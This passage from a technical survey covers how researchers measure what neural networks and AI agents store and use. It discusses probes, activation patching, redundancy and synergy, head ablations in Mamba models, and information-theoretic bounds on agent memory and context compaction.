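| one of two copies of G | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
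| R, or R exclusive-or G | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| slot K | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Information is redundant if several parts each provide it on their own, and synergistic if it appears only when parts are combined. I(part; G) misses synergistic information. I(part; G | rest) misses redundant information, and gives a copy of G the same score as K, which is unrelated to the task.

Computing both measures helps, but some cases still look the same. Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010 to divide what two parts reveal about a target into redundant information, synergistic information and information unique to each part. On this account,

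I(A; G) = redundant + unique to A,

I(A; G | B) = synergistic + unique to A.

The difference between the two measures is synergy minus redundancy, so equal amounts of each cancel. Suppose the task requires two bits, G₁ and G₂. If A stores G₁ and B stores G₂, both measures give 1 bit for A. They give the same result if A and B each store a copy of G₁ and G₂ is split between them so that neither part reveals it alone. Measuring G₁ and G₂ separately distinguishes the two cases, which is a good reason to choose narrow targets.

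The number of parts is a bigger obstacle. A bit can be split across any number of parts so that only the full set carries any information about it. A network with only 20 parts has more than a million sets of parts to check, and a large model has thousands of attention heads or recurrent channels.

### What a probe can read

A probe's result depends on the probe as well as on the activations. If a layer contains both R and R XOR G, it has 1 bit of information about G, but a linear probe can do no better than even odds because no weighted sum of the two values separates the cases where G is 0 from those where G is 1. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to combine the two values and recover the whole bit.

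Usable information depends on the chosen class of decoders. It is the log loss of the best decoder in that class that can't see the activations minus the log loss of the best one that can. If a layer stores a bit as the exclusive-or of two independent, fair bits, linear decoders get 0 bits of usable information about it. If the next layer computes the exclusive-or, a linear decoder can get 1 bit from its output. Usable information can therefore increase from layer to layer, while the data-processing inequality prevents ordinary mutual information from doing so. When a probe succeeds only at a late layer, the earlier layers may have had the same information in a form the probe couldn't decode.

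Ordinary mutual information is often too high to be informative here. Badger (2026) points out in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that a language model almost certainly gives every text in a finite dataset a different final activation vector, so in principle the vector identifies the whole text. To measure how much of the text a decoder could recover in practice, Badger froze each model, took the last layer's vector for the last token of a 512-token text, and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from it. He allowed about 96 hours of training on one V100 GPU.

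Across two architectures, the decoders identified 5.0 to 5.5 percent of the tokens from language models' vectors, compared with 4.7 percent from untrained models. They identified 33.5 to 77.0 percent from the vectors of autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. The method can therefore find detailed information when a network stores it accessibly, and training on next-token prediction did little to increase how many tokens the decoders could identify. But the last token's vector does not include the key-value cache, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the whole transformer can still use.

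Badger also reports an entropy ratio, which compares the decoder's loss with that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Language models scored 0.31 to 0.36 and untrained models 0.26 to 0.34. A decoder can get much of its score just by learning which tokens are common, so the ratio overstates what the vector contributes. Usable information avoids this by using a different baseline, a decoder that has learned the same language but doesn't receive the vector.

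A probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the network's solution to it. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object to probes for this reason and because probe losses depend on the scale and complexity of the target. One check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. In *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, Jiang (2026) swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs. The control probes stayed at the accuracy achievable from position alone, while the real ones were nearly perfect on two of three tasks. This rules out the possibility that the real probes had just memorised labels, but a probe that computes the answer from the network's record of the inputs would pass the same test.

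### Which layers make the state readable

Jiang's three tasks require a network to keep a running result. In the parity task, the network outputs after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each symbol rearranges three items, and the network outputs which of the six possible orders they are in. In the bracket-matching task, it outputs how many brackets are still open, up to ten. Jiang trained four-layer transformers, Mamba and Mamba-2 models, LSTMs and GRUs on sequences of 40 symbols, with four training runs for each combination of task and model type, and then trained a linear probe on every layer.

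The table gives average probe accuracy for two of the architectures, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Architecture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Permutations | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
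| Open brackets | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open brackets | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Jiang concludes that on parity and permutations, recurrent models make the state readable late and transformers build it up gradually, while on brackets, transformers make it readable at once and recurrent models take longer. The table supports only part of this, because the task clearly changes where the state becomes readable, but the two architectures have almost the same profile on permutations. The contrast on brackets is clearer in deeper pretrained models. On real Python code, the transformer Pythia-160M came within one percentage point of its best probe accuracy for bracket depth 55 percent of the way through its layers, while the recurrent Mamba-130M did so 83 percent of the way through.

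Jiang rejects input order as the explanation because order matters for permutations but not for parity, yet their profiles are alike. He proposes instead that parity and permutations need only a running value, while bracket matching needs a stack, a list of all the open brackets. But a running count is enough for bracket matching too, because the number of open brackets is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A simpler explanation is that a linear probe can easily read this count once a layer has added up the brackets, whereas no linear probe can read parity directly from the same kind of sum.

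Another of Jiang's experiments supports the view that counting open brackets does not require a stack. He trained some networks to report the type of the innermost open bracket and others to report the depth, using the same inputs. He then probed all of them for the bracket type, on test cases where simple counts and recent symbols did not reveal it. At the third layer, probes were right 96 percent of the time for transformers trained on type and 80 percent for Mamba. For networks trained on depth, the figures were 54 and 50 percent, where chance is 50 percent, and nonlinear probes did no better. The networks apparently did not keep the bracket types in a readable form when the task required only the depth.

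Two networks with the same design and task can also store the state in different places, so finding it in one is weak evidence of where it is in another. In one of Jiang's four GRU runs on parity, a probe on the first layer was perfect, while in the other three it was still close to chance there. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found a similar split among transformers trained to track permutations of three or five items. In some, the permutation's parity (whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps) was linearly readable in earlier layers, and later layers computed the rest of the state. In others, no layer encoded parity linearly.

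### Patching activations

In those permutation experiments, activation patching confirmed the difference that the probes found. This intervention tests whether the network uses what is stored in a particular place. The experimenter records an activation while the network runs on one input, then inserts it at the same place while the network runs on another input with a different correct answer. If the output moves towards the first input's answer, the inserted activation can affect the output. In the models that worked out parity first, patching intermediate layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected.

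A common score for patching is

r = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the network's output score for the first input's correct answer. "Clean" refers to the run on the first input, "corrupted" to the run on the second, and "patched" to the second run with the inserted activation. If the scores are 4, −2 and 3.4 respectively, then r is 0.9, or 90 percent recovery.

Networks that store G in different ways can have the same average r. If a network adds up scores from two copies of G, patching one copy gives an r of 0.5 for every pair of inputs. If G is split and each run uses a fresh R, patching one part gives an r of 1 for half the pairs and 0 for the rest, because the inserted part belongs to a different R. Both averages are 0.5, so the r for each pair is worth reporting.

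Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba-130M on each task, then probed and patched it. A probe on the last layer was 98 percent accurate on parity and 99 percent on brackets. However, removing the direction that the probe used eliminated only 0.02 percent of the accuracy above chance on parity, 0.06 percent on permutations and 0.67 percent on brackets. Patching the whole activation vector at the answer position, one layer before the end, recovered 97.5 percent of the output gap on parity and 98.4 percent on brackets.

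The network may still have used the information despite the small losses. If an activation contains two copies of G and the probe reads only one, removing the probe's direction leaves the other. In a revised version of the paper, Jiang says that such a removal cannot show whether the information is necessary, because it does not erase the information. If the output layer is linear, the last layer must have a single direction whose removal breaks the parity task, but the probe found a different one. The network picks the higher of two scores, and their difference depends on one direction of the activation, so removing that direction would make the network give the same answer every time.

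Jiang therefore tried to erase the information more thoroughly by removing a direction, training a new probe on what remained, and repeating this up to 256 times. On parity, this reduced probe accuracy in Mamba from 98 to 64 percent and reduced the network's accuracy above chance by 89 percent. Removing the same number of random directions reduced the network's accuracy above chance by 1 percent. The network evidently depended on directions that carried parity. In most runs, however, probes still performed above chance after Jiang had removed 256 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so some copies of the information remained.

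The patching result is only weak evidence about memory, though it is strong evidence about the answer. One layer before the end, the network has nearly finished computing the answer, so the vector there probably contains the information needed for the output. The experiment does not show which recurrent states carried parity through the earlier part of the sequence.

### Overlapping sets of heads

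Researchers often locate a function by ranking a network's components on some signal and removing the top ones. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether this method finds a unique set of components in Mamba. Mamba models have a gate, Δ, that controls how strongly each token overwrites the state. It opens unusually wide at boundaries such as line breaks and the token that starts a text, a pattern the paper calls the state sink. In Mamba-2, the channels in a head share one gate, so Jiang and Zhang studied whole heads.

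In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, about 5 percent of heads responded specifically to the start token. Jiang and Zhang also picked an equally large set by ranking heads on activation alone. The two sets of 254 heads shared only 13. The table gives the increase in prediction loss, in nats, from switching off each set's output, after subtracting the effect of random sets of the same size.

| Heads switched off | First eight tokens of a text | Line breaks |
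|---|---|---|
| start-token set | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| activation set | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| start-token set without the 13 shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| activation set without the 13 shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

For line breaks, two sets of heads that don't overlap both matter, so a researcher who found only one would have an incomplete map. For the first tokens of a text, the activation set has no clear effect without the 13 shared heads, so it isn't a separate location for that function.

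If removing either of two non-overlapping sets causes a loss, the sets are not complete copies of each other, because a full copy would make up for the missing set. They could be like the halves of a split bit, or they could make separate contributions. Removing both sets together helps to distinguish these cases. For two copies, the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses, which are both zero. For a split bit, the joint loss is smaller than the sum, because removing one half already loses everything.

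Jiang and Zhang ran this joint test on the start-token set and a larger group of heads that respond to two kinds of boundary. For line breaks, switching off both groups raised the loss by 9.36 nats, more than the 6.63 from adding their separate effects. They take this as evidence that the groups are not redundant, but redundant copies would produce this pattern. For the first tokens of a text, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. The same heads can therefore be redundant for one kind of prediction and depend on each other for another, although prediction loss in a large network doesn't add up as neatly as bits in a toy memory.

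The signal used to find the heads also mattered much less than their output. Removing the input-dependent part of Δ in the start-token heads of the same model changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Switching off the heads' output increased the loss by 1.73 nats on first tokens and 7.32 nats on line breaks, without adjusting for the effect of switching off random sets of heads. A signal that identifies an important component may therefore not be responsible for what that component does.

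These heads also matter for remembering. In a test where the model had to retrieve a fact from 1,024 tokens of text, it succeeded in all 30 trials normally, in none with the start-token heads switched off, and in all 30 with a random set of the same number of heads switched off. Retrieval therefore depends on the start-token heads, but they may not store the fact. They might instead set up the state in a way that other heads rely on.

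### Recurrent state, residual stream and hybrids

Most of these measurements so far have recorded layer outputs. Mamba's recurrent state is harder to record because, as *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) explains, the fast code that runs these models does not make the state at each step available. The paper instead recomputed the states from the layer's inputs and weights and checked them against the states the standard code had saved. The largest relative error was about two parts in a million.

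A probe's result can depend on whether it reads the recurrent state or the layer's output. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), a probe that judged whether sentences were grammatical scored exactly 0 on Mamba's final recurrent state, while probes on the layer's outputs scored about 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper's explanation is that the state drifts towards the same direction for every sentence and the output weights restore the differences. But fixed weights can't restore information that the state has lost, so either the state still had the information in a form the probe couldn't use, or the outputs got it from the current token or earlier positions.

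In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared the recurrent state with the residual stream without training a probe on labelled examples. Their method, the Jacobian lens, averages how small changes to an activation affect the last layer, then uses this average to translate the activation into scores for words. They looked for concepts that a model needs but the prompt does not mention, such as Seattle in a question about which state the Space Needle is in. A lens scores higher the closer it ranks the concept to the top of the vocabulary.

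In Mamba-2, the recurrent state scored higher than the residual stream on all six kinds of task. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, the state scored 0.557, the residual stream 0.475, and the two together 0.679. Wang and Reid call the two sources complementary. But combining two noisy copies of the same information also raises the score, so the higher joint score does not show that each source holds information the other lacks.

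In the Space Needle example, Seattle stayed at the top of the state's ranking at one layer from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer for part of the question and returned at the end. Other concepts behaved differently. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, May appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the state's top 100, although the model answered correctly. The lens may miss a concept that is present, because it uses one average translation for every context.

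Wang and Reid also edited the activations. Pushing both the state and the residual stream towards a new concept put that concept among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. Getting a model to reason with the new concept was much harder. For example, if an edit changes Brazil to Mexico in a question about a country's language, the answer should become Spanish. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the correct new answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the state and the residual stream together produced it in none.

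Hybrid models can store information in an attention cache as well as in a recurrent state. When Wang and Reid inserted a concept into the recurrent state of Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid, the model output its name in 93 of 99 trials. With their method for the residual stream, it did so in none. The recurrent state can therefore affect this model's output, but they did not read the attention cache. If a hybrid stores G in both places, an experimenter would have to remove both copies to find out whether either matters.

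### Discrete codes for activations

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information different parts of a transformer share, rather than looking for chosen variables as probes and lenses do. To do this, they turned the transformer's activations into discrete codes. They trained an encoder to compress a block of activations, which could cover several layers and positions, into a short vector. They then replaced that vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of K vectors and used a decoder to try to reconstruct the block from that entry. The entry's number in the list became the block's code.

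The mutual information between two blocks' codes can be computed just by counting how often each pair of codes occurs. The encoder is trained without the correct answers, so unlike a probe, it can't learn to solve the task from labels. The encoding can still lose information. With 64 codes, for instance, a block's code can carry at most 6 bits. Training also rewards accurate reconstruction, which favours large differences between activations over important ones. If K causes large changes in a block and G only small ones, the code may record K and drop G.

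Because of such losses, the researchers divided each value by the largest in the same analysis and compared only these relative values. In tasks that required planning, the activations before an answer had information about tokens beyond the next one, while in tasks with mostly local structure, the information was concentrated on the next token. The activations also had information about correct continuations that the model did not choose, but the codes can't show whether this information influenced the choice.

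For next-token predictions, the last layers and the most recent positions shared the most information with the output, though earlier blocks were still informative. Any transformer should show this peak, because the last layer's activation at the current position determines the next token's probabilities. Once that activation is known, earlier blocks therefore add no information about the model's next token, no matter how much the prediction depended on them.

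## How much an agent's task requires it to remember

Mehrotra and colleagues use the Execution Information Requirement (EIR) to measure how much an agent's task requires it to remember. EIR is the fewest bits about earlier steps that must stay accessible for the agent to complete every allowed continuation correctly. Probes and patching can show what information a network holds and uses, but not what its task requires.

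### Which histories an agent must tell apart

Suppose an agent has finished step t of its task. Two possible histories up to that point belong to the same group if the correct outputs are the same after both, for every sequence of later inputs that the task allows. With N_t groups,

EIR_t = log₂ N_t bits.

This is the idea behind causal states, applied to correct outputs and without probabilities.

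Mehrotra and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that is fixing a timezone bug and has explored the code in one of six possible ways. The agent now only has to name the file to edit and say whether a function should return a time with a timezone ("aware") or without one ("naive"). After either of the first two histories, the correct answer is dates.py and aware, so the agent can forget which of them happened. After the third, the correct answer is dates.py and naive, so the agent must keep it distinct from the first two. The six histories lead to four different pairs of answers, so the EIR is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

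As with causal states, an agent that merged two of these groups would be wrong after at least one history. *KVMem* (2026) makes the same argument about summaries of an agent's context. In the three-bit memory, the EIR is 1 bit because the task requires G but never K.

EIR does not depend on how likely the groups are. Suppose one of the four answer pairs is correct 97 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each. The entropy of the group is 0.24 bits, and an agent that remembers nothing and always answers with the most common pair is right 97 percent of the time. The EIR is still 2 bits because it also covers the rare cases.

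### What the requirement depends on

To calculate the EIR, a researcher has to specify which histories are possible, which inputs can follow, which outputs are correct and which sources the agent can reach. Information the agent receives separately, such as the task description, does not count towards the EIR. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as depending on rule files, records of past work and external documentation. A record of past work can add to the EIR, but a rule file that is the same whatever the agent did earlier adds nothing.

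How much an agent must remember can depend more on when it learns what it needs than on how long the task is. In a test called Stepwise Sum, the agent receives a new number at each of 64 steps, along with references to two of its last 16 answers. It adds the three numbers, and the last four digits of the sum are its answer for that step. Each answer has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits, and the agent learns which two it needs only when the step arrives. It therefore has to remember all 16 answers, which takes 16 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 212.6 bits. If the task required only one final total, a running total of 13.3 bits would be enough.

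With more than one step left, the agent must tell every possible set of 16 answers apart, even though it only ever uses the sum of two earlier answers. The only change to the 16 answers that preserves the last four digits of every pair's sum is adding 5,000 to all of them, which raises each sum by 10,000. The next output would then be the same, but the step after that can reveal the difference by combining the new answer, which has not changed, with an old one, which has. When only the last step remains, no later step can reveal the difference, so the requirement is 1 bit lower.

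These figures apply to a family of tasks in which the new numbers can take any value, but Mehrotra and colleagues tested agents on three fixed instances. An agent that knew it would face one of those three would need at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits to continue correctly. The software container that ran each task also held the program and random seed that had generated it. An agent with access to these could have reconstructed earlier results without remembering anything, but the tested models had no access.

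### Information pressure

Information pressure is the EIR divided by the capacity of the agent's accessible storage, C_t, with both in bits:

P_t = EIR_t / C_t.

If an agent must keep 16 values of equal size and has room for 12, the pressure is 16/12, or 1.33.

If the pressure is above 1, no agent can guarantee success on every allowed case, but an agent may still succeed on any particular one. In a simulation of the three Stepwise Sum instances, where the pressure was 1.33, storage for 12 results was always enough for a policy that knew in advance which results later steps would need. An agent can also perform well on average. At a pressure of 1.07, an agent that stores 15 of 16 values can answer about 94 percent of randomly chosen lookups.

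A pressure of 1 or less means only that the required information fits. The agent can still discard results it needs, fail to retrieve those it kept, or make a mistake in the calculation.

### Controlled tests with LACUNA

Mehrotra and colleagues built LACUNA, a framework for generating tasks with known dependencies, to separate these causes of failure. Each step combines a new input with results from earlier steps. Experimenters can change how many results an agent keeps without changing the task. In the most controlled version, the model starts every step with a fresh context that contains only the task rule, the current step and the last h results.

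The first control gives the model every result it needs. GPT-4.1 Mini scored only 0.040 on Stepwise Sum in this condition, so the researchers left it out of the memory tests for that task. With a calculator it scored 1.000, which confirms that arithmetic was the problem. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.000 without one. The researchers also ran 18,068 checks for unintended ways information could pass between steps and found none.

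The table shows how agents scored as they kept fewer results and could not recover the missing ones. In Full Lookup, the agent receives 16 labelled values and then answers 48 queries about them. The Full Lookup scores cover all four models, and the Stepwise Sum scores cover the three that passed the control.

| Results kept | Information pressure | Accuracy on Full Lookup queries | Accuracy on Stepwise Sum |
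|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| 12 | 1.33 | 0.781 | 0.292 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.498 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.194 | 0.089 |

On Full Lookup, accuracy stayed close to the share of values kept. On Stepwise Sum, it fell much faster at the same information pressure, because each wrong answer can become an input to later steps. Of the 45 steps that went wrong in one run with 12 results kept, 19 were missing an input and 26 used an earlier wrong answer. An agent can therefore make different numbers of errors on two tasks that have the same information pressure and require the same number of bits.

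Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether missing information caused the errors by restoring it in Store–Recall, a task in which the agent alternates between storing a value and recalling an earlier one. At recall steps where the required value was missing, the four models averaged 11.3 percent accuracy. Supplying the missing value raised accuracy to 100 percent, while supplying an irrelevant value of equal length lowered it to 0 percent.

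The comparison rules out prompt length as the explanation. The test is fairly easy, though, because the missing value is the correct answer, and the score of 0 probably means the models repeated whatever value they received. Stepwise Maximum is more demanding because the model still has to find the largest of several values. Accuracy over whole runs was 0.642 with nothing added, 0.714 with irrelevant values and 1.000 with the right ones. Since irrelevant values also helped a little, the difference of 0.286 between the last two scores is the better estimate of how much the missing information improved accuracy.

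A missing result does less harm if the agent can get it back. When agents could fetch a missing Full Lookup value with a single read, accuracy was at least 0.998 regardless of how they chose what to keep. Recomputing a result takes more work because the agent may first have to recompute other results it depends on. Models recovered the missing result in 69 of 88 such tests, each time with the fewest possible reads, and stopped too early in the other 19.

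### Enough room, but the wrong contents

Stepwise Sum also shows that an agent can fail even with enough storage. In one test, agents had room for exactly the 16 results they needed. Those that kept the last 16 answers scored 0.934, while those that discarded the least recently used result whenever they ran out of room scored 0.410.

The second rule fails because recent use is a poor predictor of future use in this task. The rule can keep an old result because a step used it recently, even though no later step can refer to it, and discard a newer result that a later step may need. The old result then takes up storage without affecting anything, much like slot K. On average, 13.3 of the 64 steps lacked at least one result they needed. Restoring the missing results raised the score from 0.410 to 0.934, while restoring irrelevant ones raised it only to 0.444. Doubling the storage to hold 32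 results also raised the score, to 0.925.

Working out what a task requires an agent to remember can suggest a better rule for what to discard. In Store–Recall, later steps can require the stored values but never the agent's answers to earlier recall steps, so only 8 of the last 16 results can matter. In a simulation with room for 8 results, discarding recall answers first kept the required value available at every recall step. Discarding the least recently used result left 41.7 percent of recall steps without the value they required.

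Scores for agents with commercial or open-source memory systems varied just as much from task to task. Agents using Mem0 scored 0.996 on Store–Recall but 0.367 on Stepwise Sum, while those using Graphiti scored 1.000 and 0.767. These scores can't be used to rank the systems because they did not have equal storage.

### Estimating demand from real runs

Real software tasks do not come with a list of dependencies, so Mehrotra and colleagues developed VESTIGE, which estimates memory demand from the log of a finished run. It builds a graph that links each version of a file to the actions that read or wrote it. Because a log rarely shows which files influenced an edit, VESTIGE treats each edit as depending on every file the agent had read since its previous edit.

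VESTIGE then works backwards from the files that a known correct fix changed. At each step, it adds up the lengths, in tokens, of all file versions that the agent would later use on a path to one of those files. The largest total is the run's peak demand. In 36 artificial cases with known dependencies, the method kept every required file and excluded an irrelevant one that the researchers had added.

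They applied it to 72,562 runs of software agents from three collections.

| Collection | Runs | Runs that opened a file from the known fix | Mean peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4,988 | 92.0% | 9,001 tokens |
| CoderForge | 500 | 99.0% | 73,135 tokens |
| OpenHands | 67,074 | 57.4% | 4,460 tokens |

The method assigns a demand of zero to any run that never opened a file from the known fix, but this is a gap in the method and doesn't mean the task was easy. If the OpenHands average includes those zeros, excluding them raises the mean to about 7,800 tokens, which is much closer to the figure for SWE-bench Verified.

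Peak demand did not predict failure once the researchers accounted for how hard the tasks were. They studied 3,592 OpenHands runs in which a shortened view of a file had hidden a line that the known fix changed. When they adjusted for run length, each doubling of demand was associated with a 2.2 percent increase in the odds of failure. When they also adjusted for task difficulty, estimated from other runs, the increase was 1.6 percent (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.1).

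The estimate barely changed, so this is weak evidence that difficulty explained the original association. It is better evidence that any association is small, because even at the top of the interval, ten times the demand would raise the odds of failure by only about 14 percent. The result suggests that measuring a finished run's demand is a poor way to predict failure. It does not count against EIR, which concerns the worst case and was not meant to predict single runs.

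The agents' rereading of files gave a weak positive result. In SWE-bench Verified, agents were less likely to return to a file the more text they had processed since last reading it. For files in the known fix, compared with other files, this decline was steeper in failed runs than in successful ones, by 4.9 percent for each doubling of the distance (95 percent interval 0.8 to 8.9). A second analysis, which followed each run only up to its last edit, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

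### What traces cannot show

EIR depends on every continuation the task allows, but a log records only one. A file that led to one correct fix may be unnecessary for another. The log also doesn't show how much of a file the agent needed, only that the agent read it. In the timezone example, the agent needs to remember 2 bits, but VESTIGE would count the full length of any file on the path to the fix.

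The demand estimate also depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent that gives up early reads fewer files, so failing can lower the estimate. In CoderForge, failed runs tended to have lower peak demand than successful ones.

Logs also don't clearly show what an agent remembers. If an agent never rereads a file, it may still have the contents in its context, may have lost track of them, or may be trying a different approach. The OpenHands logs do not include the full prompt at each step, so they don't show which of these happened.

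Above all, traces cannot show that missing information caused a failure. Among the 3,592 OpenHands runs, agents that later saw the hidden line succeeded 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 35.8 percent for those that never saw it. This gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences in the tasks. In LACUNA the experimenters decided who received the missing information, but in the OpenHands runs, whether an agent saw the line depended on what it chose to do.

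### Allowing some errors

EIR requires the agent to be right in every case, so it can be much larger than the memory an agent needs to be right most of the time. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest memory for a chosen error rate. They study compaction, in which an agent replaces a long context with a shorter one, usually a summary that the language model writes. The agent then receives a query and has to answer it from the shorter context.

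They prove that this is equivalent to a standard problem in communication theory, in which one person sees the history and sends a single message to another, who sees only the message and the later query. The smallest memory that keeps the error rate at or below ε is the same size as the shortest message that does so. The limit ε can apply to the average error rate over likely histories and queries, or to each history and query separately. If no errors are allowed in any case, the problem becomes counting groups of histories, as for EIR.

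An agent can need much less memory if it is allowed a few errors. Suppose it has recorded 15,000 items, each with a 64-bit identifier, and must later say whether a given item was among them. To be right every time, it needs at least 750,000 bits. If it may wrongly say yes for 1 percent of the items that were not recorded, the minimum falls to about 100,000 bits. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for this purpose, achieves that error rate with about 144,000 bits.

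Tirmazi and colleagues used this task to test an Anthropic compaction service running on Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it 15,000 web addresses and told it that it would only be queried on whether an address was in the set. Its summaries were about 14,000 bits long, and the model's answers from them were wrong 50.5 to 55.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size would be wrong about 32 percent of the time. With the full list in its context, the model was wrong on only 2 percent of queries.

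The summaries described the kinds of addresses in the list, so they held information about the past but almost none that the task required. The test covers one service and one unusual task. A Bloom filter would also be of little use to a language model that couldn't decode it, and the theory covers only how much information a memory needs, not whether a model can compute with it.

Keeping whole records, as many agents do, can take more memory than either theory suggests. Suppose the history can be any subset of 1,024 known items, and the agent must later report the whole subset. Storing one bit per item to mark whether it is present takes 1,024 bits. An agent that instead stores a 10-bit record of each item present needs room for 10,240 bits, since all the items might be present.

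### When the query is not yet known

In an account based on rate-distortion theory, which studies how much accuracy a shorter description must lose, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, choose the memory that minimises the average loss within a budget of B bits. They also give a lower limit on the error rate for a query Q with correct answer Y:

error rate ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂(number of possible answers).

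This limit is weak when the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows the query. For example, an agent might be given 16 independent four-digit numbers and later have to report one of them. Each answer has 13.3 bits of entropy, so the formula gives no limit for a 53-bit memory, which can hold four of the numbers. But the query could be about any of the 16 numbers, and 53 bits is an average of only 3.3 bits for each. Applying the same formula to each number with its 3.3-bit share gives an error rate of at least 67 percent.

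For the same reason, Colaco and Lahjouji understate the extra memory an agent needs when it doesn't know the query in advance. They put it at H(Q), the entropy of the query, which is 4 bits for 16 equally likely queries. In this example, an agent needs 13.3 bits to be certain of the answer if it knows the query in advance and 212.6 bits if it doesn't, a difference of about 199 bits.

This also affects how one should test a memory. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a shortened context's score on the question it was made for does not reliably predict its performance on later questions.

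### When several answers are good enough

EIR assumes that each situation has one correct output, but a bug often has several acceptable fixes. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) allows for this by measuring how much worse an action is than the best one available. For a given query, a set of histories can share a memory state if one action is within ε of the best for each of them. Suppose action a is worth 1.00 and action b 0.95 after one history, while a is worth 0 and b 1.00 after another. The best actions differ, but with ε = 0.05 the agent can merge the two histories and choose b.

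When several actions are acceptable after a history, comparing histories in pairs is not enough to determine how many memory states the agent needs. For example, the acceptable actions might be a or b after the first history, b or c after the second, and a or c after the third. Any two of these histories share an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable after all three, so the agent needs two memory states. The paper proves that deciding whether a given number of states is enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

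This account measures a different memory from EIR because the agent chooses the memory state after seeing the query. In the example with 16 numbers, the agent would need only 10,000 states for any one query, or 13.3 bits, which is the amount of information that has to reach the decision. The agent still has to keep all 212.6 bits somewhere until the query arrives.

The paper also tests a memory system, DeMem, that separates histories only when the data indicate that they need different answers. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, DeMem retrieved 83 percent of the evidence needed to answer them, compared with 66 percent for retrieval by similarity of description under the same budget. Its accuracy with GPT-4o mini was 0.911, against 0.888 for the next-best system. The standard deviation across runs was about 0.04 for both, so this advantage is uncertain.

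## Whether a stored memory changes what an agent does

An agent may store all the information its task requires and never act on it. The EIR does not measure this because it describes the task, not the agent. A researcher can find out what an agent acts on by measuring how well the past predicts its actions, or by adding a single memory and checking whether its actions change.

### How much history a policy uses

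Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, estimated how much of its history a fixed policy uses without looking inside it. Let A_t be the action at step t, X_t the current observation, and Z_t the observation, action and reward at step t together. They compute

L_1 = I(A_t; Z_{t−1} | X_t)

L_2 = I(A_t; Z_{t−2} | X_t, Z_{t−1})

and so on, one step further back each time. Each term is the information that one more step of history adds about the action. Their sum is I(A_t; history | X_t), which is zero for a policy that reacts only to what it currently observes.

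The sum also sets a minimum size for the agent's memory, regardless of how the agent works internally. If the memory can take C different values, the history can affect the action only through those values, so the sum cannot exceed log₂ C.

Suppose the three-bit system observes the coin flips that set K and G. When it answers, the sum is 1 bit if it reports either G or K, and 0 bits if it always answers 0. Memory Lens therefore measures the information the system uses, and includes K only if the system acts on K. It doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

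The minimum can be far below what the agent needs, because the sum cannot exceed the entropy of a single action. With 18 possible actions, the sum is at most 4.2 bits. In the earlier example with 16 four-digit numbers, the sum is 13.3 bits, but the agent has to store 212.6 bits.

Dann and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on 49 Atari games and recorded 10,000 games from each. The networks chose each action from the current frame and the three before it. How much they used the earlier frames differed sharply between games. To rule out chance results, the researchers repeatedly replaced the actions with random ones drawn according to the actions' overall frequencies. This also breaks the link between the action and the current frame, so it is not an exact test of whether earlier frames add anything.

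The separate terms do not show which frame a network reads. If a ball moves in a straight line, the frames one step and three steps back both reveal its direction. L_1 then includes this information even if the network gets it from the older frame.

For an agent with notes, measured memory use depends on whether the researcher counts the notes as memory (M_t) or observation (X_t). If the agent rereads its notes at every step and the researcher includes them in X_t, the measurement excludes everything in them. The notes are part of M_t, so the researcher has to leave them out of X_t.

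### What internal states add to the sensors

An older measure concerns what a network holds about its surroundings. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, define it as

R = I(E; internal states | S),

where E is the state of the environment and S is the state of the sensors. A camera's internal state may match a scene in great detail, but the sensor determines all of it, so R is zero.

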